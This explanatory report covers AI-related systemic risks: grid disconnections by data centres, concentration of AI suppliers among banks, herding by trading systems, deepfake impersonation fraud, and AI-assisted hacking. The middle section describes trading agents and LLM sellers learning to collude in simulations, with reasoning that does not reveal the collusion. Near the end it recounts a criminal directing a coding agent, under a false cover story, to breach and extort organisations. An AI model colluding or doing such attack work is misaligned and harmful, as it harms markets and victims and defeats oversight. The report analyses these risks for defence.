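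PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4%. Its operators restored the balance within nine minutes, against a limit of 30, and the loss did not significantly harm the grid's reliability. The event was far less severe than the AI-caused blackout that some executives have warned of, but the loss was two and a half times as large as the one in July 2024. PJM serves about 10,000 megawatts of large computing loads and forecasts up to 30,000 more by 2030 (PJM, 2026). If the same share of 40,000 megawatts disconnected at once, the grid would lose about 15,000 megawatts. The real figure could be much lower, because new sites far from a fault might stay connected.

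The obvious remedy is a ride-through requirement, which makes sites stay connected during brief disturbances. Grid operators have some experience with this problem because wind and solar farms also used to disconnect too readily. PJM and its members approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for them in 2019. Six days before the July 2026 event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for computing loads by the end of the year. This first set will not include ride-through, which PJM expects in 2027.

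NERC and PJM sent the commission separate proposals in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). PJM's proposal would require ride-through sooner than NERC's. It would apply to new sites from 16 January 2027, and existing sites would have an extra year to comply. PJM says these rules would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centres had followed them.

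Both proposals leave out smaller sites. In May NERC was considering registering computing loads of 20 megawatts or more, but in October *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) described standards that start at 50 megawatts, as PJM's do. Forty data centres of 40 megawatts each would fall outside both sets of rules, although together they would draw more power than the grid lost in July 2024.

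## Banks that rely on the same AI models and suppliers

Banks that use AI can fail together in two ways. They can all lose a service at once because they buy it from the same cloud, chip or model company. Or every service can keep working while their trading or lending systems all make the same decision because they share models or data. A falling market then falls further. Similarly, the data centres that dropped off Virginia's grid together had different owners but followed similar rules. A backup supplier helps with an outage, but not with identical decisions if it runs the same model.

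### Ten banks with one supplier

Suppose ten banks each run their payments on their own AI system, and each system fails independently on 1% of days. Ten other banks all use one supplier, which also fails on 1% of days, and when it does, payments stop at all ten.

| On any given day | Ten separate systems | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of banks down | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one bank is down | 9.6% | 1% |
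| Chance that at least three are down | 0.01% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten are down | 0.01^10, or 1 in 100 quintillion | 1% |

With the shared supplier, all ten banks would fail together three or four times a year, and nobody could pay. If the banks failed separately, customers of one that was down could often pay with a card from another. Each bank would be down three or four days a year either way, and the country would have fewer days on which any bank was down if they shared a supplier.

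Big suppliers may well be more reliable than anything a bank could build. If the shared supplier failed on only one day in 1,000, each bank would have a tenth as many outages, and each manager would have been right to choose it. But all ten banks would still lose service at the same time about once every three years. A bank has little reason to consider the risk of a joint outage when it signs its own contract, which is the main argument for a regulator to do so.

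A backup supplier helps much less if it shares a weak point with the first supplier, such as the same cloud. It also might not have enough computing capacity if ten banks switched to it in the same minute, much as Waymo's remote staff could not answer all the cars in a city at once.

### Where suppliers are concentrated

In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*. The report divided the supply of generative AI into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models, and applications. It found that chips were the most concentrated layer and that cloud computing was also concentrated among a few global companies. Most banks use chips only indirectly, through a cloud company. Two banks with different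 model suppliers may therefore share a cloud company, and two cloud companies may depend on the same chip maker. A chip shortage delays expansion for months, while a cloud failure can stop payments within seconds.

Some of the best public data on shared suppliers comes from the UK. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that the three largest suppliers in each category accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. The share for models was 18% two years earlier. These percentages count how often firms named each supplier, so the supplier of a bank's office chatbot can count as much as the supplier of its payment system.

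The two regulators repeated the survey in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Outside suppliers now provide 53% of the AI systems that firms consider highly important, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Highly important systems fell from 16% to about 7% of all AI systems, but their number rose, so banks now depend on outside suppliers for more of them than before. Only 24% of firms said they had deep knowledge of the systems they bought, compared with 77% for those they built, and 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and contracts.

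The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also warned in November of heavy reliance on a few outside providers. The same month, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described deeper connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers, though it judged the UK system resilient. In a survey by the International Monetary Fund and IOSCO, an association of securities regulators, firms in capital markets named supplier concentration as a key weakness, according to the Financial Stability Board.

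The harm from an AI outage depends on what banks use the AI for. In 2025 the Financial Stability Board found that the use of generative AI in critical functions appeared limited, so an outage might have disabled a bank's coding assistant but not its payments. The board also cited a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume, price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices. The link suggests that investors already rely on ChatGPT enough to affect markets, though busy news days could also explain it by both overloading ChatGPT and changing how people trade.

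### When systems sell together

Firms that make the same decisions are harder to spot than firms that share a supplier. Suppose 100 funds each sell their shares once the price has fallen far enough in a day, and each fund's sale lowers the price by another 0.05 percentage points. If the funds use different models, their selling points might be spread evenly between a fall of 0% and a fall of 20%. Bad news that cuts the price by 10% then makes half of them sell. Those sales lower the price by another 2.5 points, which makes more funds sell, and the fall ends at about 13.3%. If all the funds use one model that sells at 10%, all 100 sell at once and the fall reaches 15%.

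On most days the shared model would look safer. If bad news cut the price by 9%, the varied funds would push the fall to 12%, while the identical funds would not sell. A regulator who tested only that case would conclude that the identical funds steadied the market. The example probably understates the damage beyond 10%, because it assumes that buyers will take shares from 100 simultaneous sellers as readily as from a few.

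Automated trading caused fast, one-sided selling before modern AI existed. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. Trading algorithms made the fall worse, according to *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025). With AI, firms that never chose the same selling rule could still end up with one because their systems learned it from the same data.

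In lending the effect would be slower. If ten banks use a credit model that underrates restaurants, a restaurant refused by one of them cannot borrow from the other nine. Deposits could move much faster. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports a warning from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system. The committee said autonomous AI could speed up withdrawals and leave banks less time to respond, even if each system works as intended. An assistant that manages savings for a million people could react to a false rumour about a bank by withdrawing all their money from it the same morning.

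The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members and received 28 responses, covering 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Only a limited number of respondents collected data on AI-related market correlations. A regulator can count firms' contracts with a cloud company, but it could not tell from one firm's trading records that the firm was selling in step with others.

### Trading agents that colluded in simulations

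AI traders can also learn to cooperate at other people's expense. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) reviews an experiment by Dou and colleagues (2025) in which programs acted as speculators with private information about an asset's value. The programs used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and favours those that earn more. They were not told to cooperate and could not communicate, but they learned to trade less aggressively on their information than they would have under competition, which kept their profits above the competitive level.

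Dou and colleagues identified two ways this happens, one of which is the threat of punishment. In an invented example, two programs each earn $100 a day by buying slowly, which hides their information. If one buys fast, it earns $150 that day, but its rival then buys fast too, and both earn $60 a day for the next five days. Compared with buying slowly, the first program gains $50 and then loses $200, so each program learns to keep buying slowly. This works only when prices are not too efficient and the traders' information advantage is not too large.

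The other form of collusion, called "artificial stupidity", persists even in efficient markets. A program tries an aggressive trade, loses money through bad luck and gives up on such trades too soon. Programs that learn in the same way acquire the same bias, so they all end up trading timidly without any threat. This form is the more worrying one for banks that share models, because it comes from the programs' similarity. Both forms made prices less informative and markets less liquid, so it was harder to trade without moving the price. Prices in a less liquid market fall further when many funds sell.

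Large language models have colluded too. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* tested AI sellers in a market where buyers and sellers can post offers at any time. Sellers that could message one another colluded much more than those that could not, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of the research. Regulatory oversight reduced the collusion, and pressure from an authority figure increased it. The survey also covers an experiment in which the model whose written reasoning most closely matched its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level. A bank that checked its agents only by reading their reasoning could therefore miss collusion.

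Unintended collusion is closer to an accident than to AI-enabled crime, but that may change if someone notices the profits and decides to leave the system running.

### How much freedom trading agents have now

Most of this evidence comes from simulated markets, and few researchers have watched AI agents trade with one another in a live one, as *AI Agent Observability in Finance* acknowledges. Nobody has yet traced a financial crisis to generative AI. The 2026 UK survey helps to explain why, since few firms let agents act freely:

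| What firms let AI agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people still control | 80% |
| Act within set restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

Only about 100 firms completed the full survey, so 2% is about two firms. Fewer than a tenth expected agents to carry out trades within a year, and JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which relayed a Financial Times report. Human traders, who know the work well but also want to keep their jobs, think AI agents are a long way from replacing them too, according to St. Clair's *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (2026).

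Officials are more worried about future risks. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned after its March meeting that the risks could rise rapidly as firms expand their use of advanced AI (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). In June, Sarah Breeden, the bank's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that AI agents reacting in unison could amplify market swings and might require new regulation (Constantin, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). Jonathan Hall, a committee member, said in November that trading agents might collude and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

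Low adoption makes a crash caused by AI agents unlikely in the next year or so. But it also leaves little evidence of how safe such agents would be in large numbers, just as a clean record at a few water plants would be little evidence of safety across many. Banks already depend on shared suppliers, so a joint outage seems the more immediate danger.

### Supplier oversight and open models

Regulators can reply that they already manage shared suppliers. Since January 2025, UK rules have let the Treasury designate a company as a critical third party, which puts its services to the financial system under direct oversight. The Treasury designated no companies for more than a year. In April 2026 Meg Hillier, chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, complained that the powers were "sitting unused", according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*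 (2026). The Treasury has since designated arms of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and oversight was due to begin on 13 July.

That makes the reply much stronger than in April, though mainly for outages. All four companies sell cloud services, and the list includes no specialist model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, although the rules would allow it. The regime is meant to manage failures and disruption, and a model that stays online but gives ten banks the same bad advice may not count as either. The banks remain responsible for checking what they buy, but Wraight notes that 54% of firms in the 2026 survey reported difficulty applying their usual model checks to suppliers' models.

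The risk might also fall if banks used a wider range of models. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) points to cheaper open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. A bank can run one on its own computers, so an outage at the developer would not stop it. But banks running copies of the same model would still share its errors, so open-weight models do more to prevent joint outages than to prevent identical decisions. The FSB also sees an opposing trend, in which large technology companies bundle chips, cloud services and models in ways that make it harder for customers to leave. Even if banks did use different models, their decisions might not be independent, because leading companies' models made closely matching errors on forecasting questions.

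The economist Markus Brunnermeier proposes a more drastic remedy: segmented markets that preserve a human fallback. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), he argues that AI agents can learn how people think, while people may be unable to understand or anticipate the agents, which makes prices harder to interpret. This fallback would probably make trading slower and more expensive in ordinary times, and it would work in a crisis only if enough people still traded there to stay in practice.

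### Stress tests that include AI

The Treasury Committee asked for stress tests devoted to AI. In her April 2026 reply, Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected the charge that the Bank of England was taking a "wait and see" approach, but preferred to build AI into its wider testing. Its current work and that of its partners covers several separate dangers:

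| Exercise | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Industry cyber scenarios | Two severe but plausible attacks that use new AI, for firms to test themselves against | Published |
| Cyber and operational tests of the financial sector | AI scenarios within existing tests | In preparation in April 2026 |
| Bank of England scenario analysis | Economic and market outcomes of AI investment and adoption | Under way in April 2026 |
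| Project Logos, with the Bank for International Settlements | AI agents that manage portfolios in simulated markets | Under way in November 2026 |

Breeden does not say whether any of these covers ten banks losing the same model supplier on the same day. Regulators could test this fairly easily by asking each bank to run its payments for a morning without its main AI supplier, then counting how many turned to the same backup.

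Herding is harder to test because it depends on how the agents respond to one another. Breeden says the simulations could show when agents trade alike and how to prevent it, for instance by changing the goals that firms give them. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) offers a useful design for this, with some markets in which every trader runs on the same model and others in which 24 traders are split evenly between two models. It uses 14 models in all. If the same shock caused a deeper fall in the single-model markets, regulators would have grounds to limit how many firms rely on one model. If the falls were similar, regulators could focus more on outages.

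## Impersonation fraud, the AI crime experts ranked first

Nearly all the failures described so far were unintended, but the same banks, hospitals and utilities also face people who use AI to steal. In February 2019, 31 delegates at a two-day University College London (UCL) workshop ranked the crimes that AI might make possible over the following 15 years, and put audio and video impersonation first. Fraudsters have since used it to take about $25 million from one engineering firm, though official figures for total losses are hard to interpret.

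### How the UCL panel ranked 18 crimes

Fourteen of the delegates were academics, ten came from government, defence and the police, and seven came from companies. Most worked in the UK. They worked in mixed groups of four to six and rated each crime on four scales: harm to victims or society, profit to the criminal (which could mean terror as well as money), how achievable the crime was, and how hard it would be to defeat. The organisers asked them to rate each scale independently, so a crime that nobody could yet commit could still score high for harm.

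Each group arranged sticky notes on a grid with one space in each end column and four in the middle column, which forced them to pick out the extremes instead of calling everything dangerous. The organisers averaged the groups' scores and rescaled them so that an average crime scored zero on each scale. For each crime, they then added harm to profit and achievability to difficulty of defeat, and kept the smaller sum.

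Suppose one crime scores 1.8 for being easy to commit and hard to stop but 0.3 for harm and profit, while another scores 1.0 on both. The first has the higher total but ranks lower, because each crime is ranked by the lower of its two scores. A trivial crime therefore can't rank near the top however easy it is, and neither can a terrible crime that nobody could carry out.

Impersonation scored high on all four scales. The delegates imagined fake video calls from children to their elderly parents, phone calls asking for access to secure systems, and false footage of public figures. Five other crimes were also in the top band: driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing (deceptive messages written for one victim), disruption of AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail, and fake news written by AI. Forged art and music ranked last.

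The ranking records what worried a small group and gives no probabilities. The organisers suggested most of the crimes, and the news probably had some influence too. During the workshop, a story broke about a text generator that its makers thought might be too dangerous to release.

### What became of the top six

The panel was right about impersonation and tailored phishing, which now often occur together. Its concern about driverless vehicles was premature. Robotaxis carry passengers in many American cities, but no terrorist attack using one is well documented. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists a January 2025 warning about copycats of the New Orleans vehicle attack, in which a man drove the truck himself. An attacker who can hire a truck has little reason to defeat a robotaxi's safety systems.

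The panel also considered attacks on AI-controlled systems before there were many such systems to attack. It expected these attacks to be harmful and profitable but difficult, because they require detailed knowledge of the target. Utilities still use AI mostly to predict and advise, so few of their systems are controlled by AI, and an attacker can usually do damage through a utility's ordinary computers.

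Blackmail has grown, but in a different form from the one the panel imagined, in which AI would search people's emails and browsing histories for secrets and then write each victim a personal threat. In 2025 the FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish intimate images. Much mass sextortion is cruder than the panel expected. INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026) cites 600,000 detections of sextortion in Africa by the security company TrendAI, mostly bulk emails sent through a network of infected computers. AI seems to matter more for fabricating evidence, which the panel mentioned only as a variant. Criminals can now produce a realistic explicit image from a single ordinary photograph.

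The panel correctly predicted that AI would produce fake news but probably underestimated the profit, which it rated below average. INTERPOL reports that fraudsters have since used deepfakes (fabricated video or audio made with AI) of national leaders to advertise fake trading platforms. These deepfakes are more advertisements than news, but they exploit the same trust.

The platforms also claimed to trade with AI, so they were what the panel called snake oil, or fraudulent products sold as AI. The panel put snake oil and hacking by AI in its middle band, and both ratings now look too low.

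### Which check a cloned voice defeats

Impersonation fraud is much older than AI. The fraudster pretends to be someone the victim trusts, gives a reason to pay quickly and perhaps secretly, and moves the money through other people's accounts. AI helps the fraudster most when the victim wonders whether the caller is genuine. People usually decide by recognising a voice or a face, and an imitation made from recordings can fool them.

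The FBI describes AI in several established kinds of fraud. One is business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a boss or supplier to divert a company's payment. The last column below gives a check that would still work against a perfect imitation:

| Fraud | What AI imitates | Check it defeats | Check that still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | An executive's writing, voice or face | Recognising the boss | Ringing the boss on a known number |
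| Relative in distress | A family member's voice | Recognising the voice | Ringing the relative directly |
| Investment fraud | A celebrity's endorsement, or a friendly adviser's messages | Trusting a familiar face, or spotting a copied script | Looking the firm up in the financial regulator's register |
| False job applicant | A candidate's voice or face | A video interview | Meeting the candidate in person |

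These checks work because the victim chooses how to make contact. A call to the finance director's usual number reaches the finance director, however good the imitation was. The check fails if a criminal has taken over that number. In a SIM swap, a fraudster persuades a phone company to transfer somebody's number to a new SIM card, so calls to that number reach the fraudster. INTERPOL reports more than 123,000 fraudulent SIMs in Kenya in 2025.

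Many fraudulent emails used to be badly written, which was some help in spotting them. AI can now imitate an executive's tone, a company's jargon and the usual signature. According to INTERPOL, fraudsters also write from free email services, which gets them past filters designed to catch forged company addresses.

Some impersonators try to gain access to accounts before seeking money. In May and December 2025, the FBI warned the public about criminals posing as senior US officials. The May warning described text messages and AI-generated voice messages that built trust before the sender tried to get into the recipient's personal accounts. Calling back to check would work here too, but a junior official may hesitate to call a cabinet member's office to ask whether a friendly message was real.

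### Arup's video call and two later cases

Early in 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK. The message mentioned a confidential transaction, and the employee suspected phishing, but dropped that suspicion after joining a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues.

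Hong Kong police said that everyone else on the call was fake, and that the fraudsters had made the likenesses from publicly available video and audio. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25 million) to five local bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. The police described the case in February 2024 without naming the firm. In May, Arup confirmed that it was the victim and said that its internal systems had not been compromised.

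The employee's first judgement was correct, but the video call changed their mind. The call was a poor check because the fraudsters had arranged it. Several fake colleagues may also have been more persuasive than one, since it is harder to question an executive in front of a group. The 15 transfers averaged about $1.7 million each. Arup would have had a chance to discover the fraud before each one if its bank or payment software had held every transfer of that size until a second person rang the chief financial officer on a number from the company directory.

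A 2025 case linked to Senegal ended better. According to INTERPOL, fraudsters tried to divert $7.9 million from a petroleum company through business email compromise, but the authorities froze the destination account. INTERPOL does not say whether these fraudsters used AI, though it describes AI-written emails as part of the usual method. Freezing the account works either way, because it doesn't depend on how convincing the emails are.

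In a Ugandan case, fraudsters circulated a deepfake of a prominent public figure to promote a fraudulent investment scheme, which caused more than $2 million in losses before the authorities intervened. The scheme targeted people investing their own savings, and rules about company payments don't protect them.

### What the FBI's AI figures count

In the United States, schemes like the Ugandan one account for far more of the reported losses than transfers like Arup's. The FBI's annual report first gave figures for AI in its 2025 edition, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Of about a million complaints, 22,364 (2.2%) were labeled "AI related". Reported losses in those complaints came to $893 million, or 4.3% of the year's $20.9 billion.

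| Type of fraud | Losses in AI-related complaints | All reported losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Technical support | $19 million | $2.13 billion | 0.9% |
| Romance and family distress | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Impersonating government | $7 million | $798 million | 0.9% |

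The UCL panel gave impersonation its lowest score for profit because it thought individuals would be easier targets than institutions. These totals broadly support the panel, although Arup's loss shows that an institution can lose a great deal at once.

The label means only that a complaint mentions AI. It covers victims who heard a cloned voice, those who wrongly suspected one, and those who put money into a fake "AI trading" scheme run entirely by people. It misses anyone who never noticed the AI. The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion in investment losses demonstrates that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the gap doesn't demonstrate it, because it would be the same if AI had played no part in the other losses.

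The label also doesn't mean that AI caused the loss, since some of these victims would have believed a script written by a person. Several of the figures depend on very few cases. The $30 million for business email compromise comes from 135 complaints, so one more case the size of Arup's would have raised it by more than 80%. The breakdown by type of crime covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints.

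People who gave their age as 60 or over reported 39% of the AI-related losses and 37% of all losses. These similar shares give little reason to think that cloned voices work especially well on older people, or that AI has changed who loses the money.

Any estimate that includes unreported crimes has to guess at the missing cases. According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America estimated the true cost of AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion. That figure and the federation's $148 billion estimate for all online crime are each about seven times the corresponding FBI figure. Using one multiplier for both assumes that victims of AI fraud report it as often as other victims do, and that they recognise the AI when they report it. Adding the $6.3 billion to the $148 billion would count the AI losses twice,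 because the FBI applies its AI label to complaints already in its total.

### INTERPOL's 55% and Europol's assessments

INTERPOL (2026) announced in August 2026 that AI was enabling 55% of reported cybercrimes across Africa, and its full report words the finding in much the same way. But the 55% is almost certainly a share of countries, not of crimes. It comes from a survey about how often AI featured in cybercrime cases, with possible answers from "never" to "frequently", and adds the 47% for "occasionally" to the 8% for "frequently". Thirty-six countries took part, and those percentages match 17 and three countries.

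The difference could be very large. Suppose each of the 36 countries had the same number of cases, and AI featured in 5% of cases in countries that answered "occasionally", 50% in countries that answered "frequently", and none elsewhere. AI would then feature in (17 × 5% + 3 × 50%) / 36, or about 6.5%, of all cases.

The real share could also be higher than the police think, because officers who can't recognise a cloned voice may answer "rarely" even if voice cloning is common in their country. In the same survey, only 8% of intelligence analysts had advanced expertise in AI, and INTERPOL says most front-line officers have no training in recognising AI-generated material.

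Europol's reports describe a growing role for AI in fraud but don't quantify it. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) calls fraud the fastest-growing area of organised crime and says that generative AI lets fraudsters make more personalised and convincing approaches. Europol's *The blueprint of criminal opportunism* describes criminal networks using AI to expand their operations while reducing their risk. ASIS International's *Fraud Now Fastest Growing Area Organized Crime* puts losses from cyber-enabled fraud in the EU at $64.1 billion in 2025, but doesn't separate out the fraud that involved AI.

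A different set of African figures may better show how fraud is changing. INTERPOL reports that losses from cybercrime rose from $192 million to $484 million between 2024 and 2025, while identified victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000. The average loss per victim barely changed, from about $5,490 to about $5,560. This weakly suggests that criminals were reaching more people without taking more from each, though better reporting could produce the same pattern.

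### When an attempt pays

Fraudsters reach more people when each attempt costs less. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *T* the average takings from a success, and *c* the cost of the attempt. An attempt pays, on average, when *p* × *T* is greater than *c*. The figures here are invented:

| How the fraudster works | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Takings from a success | Average profit per attempt |
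|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes to each victim | $20 | 1% | $1,000 | A loss of $10 |
| AI writes, and is equally convincing | $0.50 | 1% | $1,000 | $9.50 |
| AI writes, and is a tenth as convincing | $0.50 | 0.1% | $1,000 | $0.50 |

The success rate needed to break even is *c* / *T*, which falls from 2% to 0.05% with AI. AI can therefore increase fraud even if it is less persuasive than a human fraudster. Poorer victims also become profitable to target. At a 1% success rate, the average takings per victim needed to break even fall from $2,000 to $50.

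An elaborate fraud like the one at Arup involves much larger sums. If the research and fake video for each attempt cost $50,000 and a success would likely bring in $25 million, the fraud would be profitable as long as more than one in 500 attempts succeeded.

Besides producing messages, fraudsters have to pay a share to the people who lend them bank accounts, and they run some risk of arrest. Labour was already cheap in one large part of the business, because organised groups in Southeast Asia force trafficked people to run cryptocurrency investment frauds, according to the FBI. AI saves these groups less money per message, but it can quickly generate thousands of conversations that each look different to the victim.

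Defences change the same quantities. If banks recover a share *r* of what victims pay, an attempt is profitable only if *p* × (1 − *r*) × *T* is greater than *c*. At a 1% success rate, banks would have to recover more than 95% of the money to make the 50-cent attempt unprofitable, but only more than 80% for the $50,000 plan. Expensive attacks on companies like Arup should therefore be easier to deter than cheap messages sent in bulk.

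### Call-backs and payment delays

Call-back rules require staff to ring a known number before making a large payment. The main evidence for them is how these frauds work. At Arup, checking with head office exposed the fraud, but only after the money was gone.

The calls cost little. Suppose a company makes 2,000 payments a year large enough to need a call, each call takes five minutes, and staff time costs $50 an hour. The calls would take about 167 hours and cost about $8,300 a year, so they would pay for themselves if they prevented one $1 million fraud every 120 years.

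A call-back rule fails if the clerk skips the call because the boss seems to want speed and secrecy. Like the code freeze at Replit, the rule is only an instruction unless software enforces it. If the payment system holds the money until a second person confirms the transfer, the safeguard doesn't depend on the clerk's willingness to question the boss.

A company choosing a defence against fraud should count all the fraud it would stop, whether or not AI was involved. If call-backs had prevented every AI-related case of business email compromise in the FBI's figures, they would have saved only about 3% of AI-related losses. They would also have protected much of the other $3 billion that businesses lost to this kind of fraud.

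Delaying a payment gives the victim time to reconsider and the bank time to ask questions, but it helps only if someone discovers the fraud before the delay ends. That is plausible for a false invoice, but much less so for an investment fraud in which the victim watches fake profits grow for months.

Recovering money after a fraudulent transfer also depends on speed. The FBI has a team that tries to freeze these transfers, and it urges victims to report them as quickly as possible. African banks often cannot freeze an account without a court order, which INTERPOL says can take weeks or months.

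Cryptocurrency is a bigger obstacle. AI-related complaints that mentioned it accounted for $659 million of the $893 million lost. A bank can delay a customer's transfer to buy cryptocurrency, but it cannot recall the cryptocurrency once the customer has sent it on.

Reaching victims while they are still paying may work better. The FBI says that Operation Level Up, its campaign against cryptocurrency investment fraud, has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024. That estimate depends on how much more the victims would otherwise have lost, which nobody can observe. Even if it is right, the reduction is small compared with the $7.2 billion that Americans reported losing to this kind of fraud in 2025 alone.

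### Bank liability and SIM registration

Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending a domestic payment, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving firms split the cost, which gives the receiving firm a reason to look for accounts that fraudsters use. It might otherwise lack one, because the victim is usually another firm's customer.

The rules cover consumers, charities and very small businesses, so they would not protect a company as large as Arup. Reimbursing victims also doesn't reduce what fraudsters take unless it leads banks to stop more payments. Some customers may take less care if they expect a refund, although most would still want to avoid fraud, since a refund only returns their own money.

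Phone companies can make it harder to obtain numbers under false names. INTERPOL reports that attempts at mobile fraud fell by 19% in Tanzania after stricter enforcement of SIM registration, and that a Nigerian policy of linking SIM cards to national identity numbers significantly reduced fraud in 2024. It also says that fraud hotspots shifted in 2025 to Cameroon, Mali and Tanzania. The two statements about Tanzania may measure different things, but before-and-after comparisons still call for caution, because fraud can fall in one country partly by moving to another.

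### Detection tools and their errors

People can't reliably detect cloned speech. In a UCL experiment published in 2023, listeners who knew that some clips were fake identified the fakes only 73% of the time. A finance clerk who gets an urgent call and isn't expecting a fake voice would probably do worse, and voice cloning has improved since then. The FBI lists some signs of fakery from job interviews, such as lips that don't match the words and coughs that can be heard but not seen. An employer who relies on these signs will catch clumsy impostors but may trust skilled ones more because they don't show them.

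Software that detects cloned voices can give mostly false warnings, as the pump monitor did, because genuine callers far outnumber fraudsters. Suppose a bank receives a million calls, 100 of which use a cloned voice, and its detector catches 90% of the clones and wrongly flags 1% of genuine callers. It will flag 90 fraudsters and about 10,000 customers, so fewer than one alert in 100 will be correct.

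The bank can't reasonably refuse service to 10,000 customers, but it could call each of them back. At five minutes a call, that would take about 840 hours, or roughly nine hours for each fraudster caught, which might well be worthwhile if the accounts are large. The detector would miss the other ten fraudsters, so staff should not treat the lack of an alert as proof that a caller is genuine.

The UCL delegates doubted that software could detect fakes in the long run, and thought changes in people's behaviour might be the only effective defence. But they were also concerned that people who learn to distrust recordings will find it easier to dismiss genuine evidence of a crime. Call-backs largely avoid this problem, because a clerk who rings back about every large payment doesn't have to decide which voices sound false.

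## Hacking, extortion and theft with AI

Hackers break into computer systems rather than tricking people into paying, as fraudsters do with cloned voices. They then steal money, sell data or demand a ransom. This used to take scarce technical skill and many hours of work, but AI agents now provide some of that skill and do some of the work. How much they contributed varies widely between the best-known cases. In one of the most alarming, an attack on supermarket freezers, nobody has established that the attackers used AI.

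### The extortion of at least 17 organisations

In 2025 a criminal used Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it unless they paid. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and a defence contractor. The criminal used this threat instead of encrypting the victims' files and demanding payment for the key, as in an ordinary ransomware attack.

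The agent did much of the technical work. It searched thousands of remote-access points for weak ones, helped break into networks, gathered passwords and disguised malware. It then sorted the stolen records, studied each victim's finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. Most demands fell between $75,000 and $500,000.

The offender chose the crime and gave the agent a file of standing instructions, which included preferred methods, rules for ranking targets, and a cover story that the user was testing clients' security with their permission. Someone who could write such a file probably already knew a fair amount about hacking. The case is therefore weaker evidence that AI turns beginners into hackers than that it lets capable criminals attack more victims.

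Anthropic could see what the offender asked the agent to do, which outside investigators seldom can, and its report reflects poorly on its own product. But the company doesn't say how many victims paid, so outsiders don't know whether the campaign made much money. Anthropic banned the accounts and began building software to detect similar use.

### The Binance theft and the victim's own AI tool

On 29 October 2026, thieves took $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026). That is about seven times the losses in all the AI-related complaints the FBI received in 2025. Randall's *Binance hack* (2026) reported the next day that suspicion had fallen on TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. The FBI later also blamed North Korea.

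EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports the cryptocurrency exchange's account of how thieves spent months getting in. Binance said a tampered download for software developers, a fake recruitment process and its own internal AI tools helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on its wallets, the systems that hold customers' cryptocurrency. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that only the use of the AI tool was new, and that the other steps needed no AI.

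An internal AI tool is useful to both thieves and staff because it can reach many systems and people trust what it sends them. If a company's assistant can install software on 200 engineers' laptops, a thief who hijacks it can reach all of them without breaking into each one. Narrower permissions for the assistant might help the company in this case, but better AI would not.

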